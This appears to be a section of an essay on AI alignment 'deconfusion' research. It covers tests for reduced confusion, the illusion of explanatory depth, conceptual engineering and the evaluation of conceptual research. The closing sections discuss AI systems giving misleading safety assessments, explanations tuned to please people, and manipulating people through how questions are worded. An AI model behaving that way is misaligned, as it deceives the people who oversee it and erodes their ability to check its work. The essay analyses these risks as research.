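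Suspended Reason also quotes Chalmers as saying that people who work in relative isolation make mistakes and reinvent things but also have new ideas, and that engaging with others too early can reduce all three. FDT fits this description fairly well. Schwarz found that its account of rival theories contained errors and that it closely resembled earlier proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, but he also thought the paper made a significant point.

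The survey began with an offer of money in 2020 to anyone who could find clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas that Yudkowsky and another blogger, Scott Alexander, had presented as their own. Suspended Reason found the question too large to answer, and the planned summary of Yudkowsky's writing on language is still missing. Suspended Reason tentatively concludes that LessWrong and analytic philosophers reached similar views about words by different routes, and that the philosophers did so first. Yudkowsky credits some of his sources, including the pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce and William James. In at least one case Yudkowsky was first, since his advice to stop using a disputed word came several years before Chalmers's very similar method.

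The survey includes an interview with Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher who read LessWrong as a graduate student. He thought its discussions were like those of good amateurs or junior professionals, and not far from what some philosophy departments were doing. He also defends conceptual analysis against the charge that it treats every word as the name of something real. Socrates made that mistake when he looked for a thing called piety. Livengood thinks twentieth-century philosophers such as Carnap improved on Socrates because they could study how people use the word "piety" without assuming that piety exists.

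Livengood thinks the method's long lists of puzzle cases remain useful to people who want to build something. His example is the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who works through philosophers' puzzles about causation and knowledge, writes a formal definition, and then adjusts it to the problem he needs to solve, even if the result looks odd as an account of what the word ordinarily means. Demski proposed using MacAskill's cases in much the same way, except that Halpern already has a definition to adjust.

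## How can anyone tell that confusion has been reduced?

Demski's plan to use MacAskill's cases to improve functional decision theory doesn't specify how he would know whether the work had succeeded. A chemist can check a substance's purity by measuring its melting point. No comparable measurement exists for confusion, though writers on deconfusion and conceptual engineering have proposed several tests.

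| Test | What counts as failure | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable feeling (Yudkowsky) | Some dissatisfaction remains | Only the person who was confused |
| No more accidental nonsense (Soares) | People contradict themselves or ask questions that have no answer | Someone who does not share the confusion |
| Accuracy (Shimi) | The result does not fit the intuitions people began with | Anyone who has those intuitions |
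| Usefulness (Shimi) | The result does not help with the application | People who try to apply it |
| Fruitfulness (Carnap) | The concept appears in few laws or theorems | Researchers in the field, often years later |
| Fitness for purpose (conceptual engineers) | The concept does not serve its purpose, or the purpose is a bad one | People who use the concept and people it affects |

### Nonsense, accuracy and usefulness

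Soares's test works best where there is a proof, as there is with infinity. But his definition concerns nonsense people talk by accident, so they are unlikely to catch it themselves, and their colleagues will miss it too if they share the confusion. People can also pass the test without understanding much. For example, a reasoner who gives equal weight to every state of the world is consistent but never learns from experience.

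Soares's remark about the fourteen-year-old who reads Bostrom suggests a more public test. Researchers could teach a new set of concepts to one group of newcomers and not to another, then ask both groups the same unfamiliar questions. Judges who did not know who had been taught the concepts could count the contradictions in the answers. This would show whether one person can pass clarity on to another, which is what Soares admired in Maxwell. It would not show that the group with fewer contradictions was right, because people who have learned a dogma well also answer consistently.

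Shimi argues that deconfusion is easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research, while expecting readers to object that it is too fuzzy to check. A handle should fit people's initial intuitions and help with the application. A new language succeeds if people can use it to make the handles they wanted it for, and those handles can be checked in the same two ways. People may still disagree about the results, but they are arguing about something fixed and concrete.

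Accuracy, meaning fit with intuitions, is a poor test of a definition when the intuitions are wrong. If someone's intuitions contradict one another, a definition that fits all of them will be contradictory too. Cantor's definition of "same size" doesn't fit all our intuitions, and mathematicians were right to keep it. Shimi would let the application decide in such cases, so a definition has to be judged mainly by its usefulness.

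Usefulness can be a demanding test of whether confusion has been reduced, depending on the application. Shimi once took a cooking class in which the chef explained what different techniques do to food, and was still using the explanation years later. A cook who has misunderstood roasting finds out when the food turns out badly. An explanation meant only to satisfy someone's curiosity can hardly fail the test. If a concept is needed to control an AI system more capable than people, its failure may become apparent only once the system is running.

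### Does a dissolved question feel different?

In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky describes dissolving a question as "an unmistakable feeling" and compares it to waking up, since people who wake know they are awake, even though dreamers don't know they are dreaming. He cautions that people can wrongly believe they have finished, although those who have finished will know it.

Given this caveat, feeling finished doesn't prove that a question has been dissolved. If everyone who has dissolved a question feels finished, then someone who is still dissatisfied has more to do, but someone who feels finished may have more to do as well. The comparison with waking has the same weakness, because people sometimes dream that they have woken up.

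Even dissatisfaction may be an unreliable sign of confusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads and the other has arrow tails. They still look unequal to people who have measured them and read about why the illusion occurs. If the feeling that a question is open works the same way, it could survive a complete explanation, and people would keep looking for something that isn't there. Yudkowsky assumes that a good enough explanation will remove the feeling, but he offers no evidence beyond his own experience.

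Yudkowsky asks for an account of how the mind produces each intuition. This is a better test, because other people can check the account for missing steps. People who try to write one may also change their minds about how well they understand the subject.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied how well people think they understand everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how each of 48 items works, then wrote explanations of four of them, describing how each step causes the next. After that they tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding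 again.

People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result. Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts and children.

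*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. Participants rated six items, explained one, and then rated all six again. In the last two experiments, some participants copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table shows how far the average rating fell on the seven-point scale.

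| Experiment | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | People who only copied a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: mechanical devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | No such group |
| 2: mechanical devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural events and economic questions | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell again, but participants also lost confidence about things they had not tried to explain, such as how snow forms. The average fall was larger for those items than for the ones they had explained, though Meyers and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference because it varied from item to item. Most researchers have assumed that trying to explain a zipper makes people notice gaps in what they know about zippers, which doesn't account very well for the lost confidence about other things. People who copied the text lowered their ratings too, so part of the fall had nothing to do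 with explaining. In the third experiment, their ratings fell almost as much as other people's did for the item they had explained.

Some participants may also have misunderstood the question at first. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker, and who wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, when a psychologist asks people how well they understand a zipper, they may rate how well they can use it. Misunderstanding can't fully explain the drop in ratings, because Meyers and colleagues told people from the start of their last two experiments to rate their ability to explain each step, and the ratings still fell.

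These experiments are a reason not to trust an untested feeling of clarity, and to be careful with a sudden feeling of confusion. Someone who struggles to explain "optimization", as Soares did, may also feel confused about goals, beliefs and agency afterwards, without having learned anything about them.

Most people in these studies were not researchers, and a zipper is much simpler than an agent. But Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, mentions recent views that scientists may not be so different from laypeople, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists have the illusion too. Rozenblit and Keil's participants were also given an expert's explanation to compare with their own, but nobody can give researchers in agent foundations such an explanation of agency.

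Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends formal modelling and preregistration as other ways to find gaps in understanding. In preregistration, researchers publish their predictions and plans before collecting data. Formal work exposed one such gap by showing that some of the requirements behind logical induction conflict. Preregistration is harder to use when a new definition doesn't predict anything.

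### When clarity ends an inquiry too early

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, explains how the feeling of clarity could mislead even careful people. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought about something enough. Nguyen hypothesizes that they often treat confusion as a signal to continue and clarity as a signal to stop. If so, anyone who can make an idea feel clear without helping people understand it can stop them from looking for its flaws.

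People who understand something can classify its parts, see how they are connected, find new explanations and pass their understanding on. A conspiracy theory gives its believers an exaggerated sense of doing all this, because it lets them explain every event and classify every action with little effort. This effect can also be unintended. Institutions often introduce numerical scores for good administrative reasons, but a single figure for a country's quality of life can make the subject seem clearer than it is.

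Nguyen is writing mainly about everyday decisions, but also discusses J. D. Trout's different standard for science. Trout argues that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge an explanation by whether their model makes good predictions. Nguyen allows that this may be right in science and philosophy, where people can pursue a question over generations.

Deconfusion is a long-term project too, so Trout's advice seems to apply to it. But a definition of agency may make few testable predictions. Researchers then have to judge it by whether it helps them classify cases, see connections and explain things to colleagues, and a bad system of ideas can seem to provide the same abilities. Everyone in a small field may enjoy using a new vocabulary and become fluent in it without becoming less confused.

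### Is it easier to judge a concept than a theory?

Conceptual engineers seem to avoid these problems, because they can ask whether a concept serves its purpose. For example, a philosopher could ask which concept of free will we should use instead of trying to discover what free will is. McPherson and Plunkett (2022), in *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics*, argue that this is not generally easier than traditional philosophy. Which concept we should use is a question about values, and such questions are notoriously hard to settle.

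To tell whether confusion has been reduced, we need a standard for judging concepts. Not every standard is worth adopting, since there are presumably some by which physicists should use "electron" to mean breath mints. But we can judge our standards only by other standards we already accept, which is like checking a ruler against itself. McPherson and Plunkett are cautiously optimistic that people are entitled to trust their own concepts to some extent, though they consider the problem difficult.

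If we use a familiar standard such as justice, we face at least as much disagreement about what is just as about free will. If a newspaper reported that moral theorists had discovered that abortion is permissible in the first trimester, readers would think the journalist incompetent, whatever their own view of abortion.

Agreeing on a standard may lead us back to the original question. To choose between a broad and a narrow definition of "torture", we would probably have to ask what rights people have and how institutions should protect them. Philosophers already argue about this when they ask what torture is and why it is wrong. If we want concepts that match the divisions in nature, as Soares does, we have to find out where those divisions are, and it is not clear that we can do this through experiments or conceptual analysis.

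McPherson and Plunkett argue that it is not enough for a concept to serve our goals, because people often discover that their own goals were confused or objectionable, and because other people have different goals. Choosing a standard because it is easy to apply does not help either. They compare this to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there, although he lost them elsewhere.

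They accept that some of these questions are easy. For example, they think it is fairly easy to see that people should stop using certain slurs. Differential privacy is another easy case, because mathematicians can prove that a method provides the protection people want from it. The argument matters most when people disagree about what a concept is for, as happened with MIRI's research on agency.

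### What was MIRI's theory supposed to do?

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) identifies four arguments that people had given for MIRI's agenda, which was also called "highly reliable agent designs". The last column of the table explains what failure would mean for each argument.

| Argument | What the research would provide | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
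| Incidental utility | Some knowledge relevant to safety, such as how flawed decision procedures could make AI systems fail | Nobody learns anything relevant to safety |
| Deconfusion | Enough understanding of minds and agency to find and fix safety problems, even without an exact theory | People stay confused, or their understanding does not help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI system that people understand and can trust | Nobody can build such a system from the theory |
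| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do, however engineers built it | The theory cannot predict some agent |

The arguments are not mutually exclusive, since a theory that could predict any agent would also make people less confused. But Rice and Manheim say that the claims behind them partly conflict, and that supporters sometimes used more than one argument or did not make clear which they meant. Some critics seemed to attribute the prediction argument to MIRI, but Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had used it. They did find one supporter, John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. People had been arguing about whether the research was useful while meaning different things by "useful", which is the sort of confusion the research was meant to clear up.

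How successful logical induction seems depends on the argument used to judge it. It removed a puzzle about probability, so it is at least a partial success at deconfusion. But nobody can use it to build a safe AI system or predict what a language model will do.

Removing confusion might not make AI safer either. Rohin Shah argued that an imprecise theory of agency would be too many steps away from a real AI system to help much. Richard Ngo pointed out that work on machine learning safety removes confusion too, so MIRI's agenda may not be the best way to do it. Both objections could still be correct even if MIRI's researchers became much less confused, so evidence that people understand agency better is not enough to show that the research has served its purpose.

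### Who can check conceptual research?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, classifies research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields they can mostly check whether a number has improved, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In sciences like biology they also have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing, but they can run further experiments and check the mathematics. Carlsmith calls work "conceptual research" if people can't easily evaluate it in either way. They have to think and argue about it instead, and they don't get to see the answer before they need it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

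The definition depends on how people can evaluate the work, not on how much conceptual thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Carlsmith does count the 2016 work on logical induction and Kenton and colleagues' account of agency. Mathematicians can check the proofs about logical inductors, but those proofs don't show that the definition of a logical inductor captures good reasoning about mathematics. People still have to decide that by thinking about it.

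Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because disagreements in fields like philosophy are so common and last so long. Philosophers agree more about whether an argument is new or forceful than about whether its conclusion is true. Judges could therefore reward good deconfusion work without being able to tell whether it reached the right answer.

This matters for Carlsmith's hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make more powerful systems safe. People have to evaluate that research, both to train the systems and to know when to rely on them. He is more optimistic about automating research that experiments can test, and thinks AI systems could then use such research to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a system's training data, then see whether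 physicists who don't know string theory can use the system to reproduce those results. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy, where there is rarely an agreed answer to compare with, but suggests starting with narrower questions on which philosophers do agree.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to study something else, such as its honesty, and judge how much they can infer from that about its alignment. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed in tasks like this, so mistakes may go unnoticed.

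A clear explanation from an AI system could make it harder to tell whether confusion has been reduced. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things that they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access becomes easier. If developers also train systems to give explanations that people like, the systems may become better at making people feel that they understand than at helping them understand.

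In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith adds that philosophy may be even harder to evaluate than other conceptual research. Forecasters eventually find out what happened, so we can grade their old forecasts to learn which methods work. Philosophers may come to agree with one another, but they have no comparable way to find out whether they are right. In ethics especially, there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to new cases, only ways that people would or would not endorse after reflection.

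His most worrying example is manipulation. Brainwashing obviously counts, but it is less clear when emotional rhetoric does. An AI system that can predict people's reactions very accurately will face many cases that nobody has thought about, and it may not be able to settle them by asking people. If it predicts that people will approve of a tactic under one wording of the question and object under another, choosing the wording already influences them. If its concept of manipulation is wrong, the people who most need to notice the error may be the ones it has manipulated.
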